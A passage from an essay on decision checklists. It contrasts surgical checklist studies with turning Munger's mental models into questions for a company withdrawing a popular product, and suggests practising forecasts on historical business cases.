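Pilots' checklists avoid much of this difficulty because they name particular actions, and a pilot can see whether each one is done. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist also names particular actions, such as confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges. In a 2009 study of eight hospitals around the world, the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent when teams began using it. But when hospitals in Ontario were required to adopt surgical checklists, a 2014 study found no significant fall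 in deaths. One possible reason is that some teams filled in the form without changing what they did.

Munger's models could become more useful if someone turned them into questions about a particular kind of decision. A company that is about to replace a popular product might ask:

- Did the people in our tests know that they would lose the old version?
- Did anyone change their mind after hearing another person object?
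- Can we withdraw the old version in one city first?
- How quickly could we bring it back?

The first two questions come from deprival and social proof, and the other two come mostly from knowing how a drinks company works. A psychologist with no business experience would probably miss the last one, and the second might not occur to an executive who knows no psychology. All four are easy to write in hindsight, so a company would still have to test the list on new launches.

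The players in the debiasing game and the doctors in Mamede's experiment learned soon after each judgment whether they were wrong. Executives seldom do, but a manager could get some of the same practice by reading old cases with the endings removed, writing down a forecast for each, and then reading the result. The cases would have to include successes such as diet Coke, or the manager would learn to expect a revolt every time.
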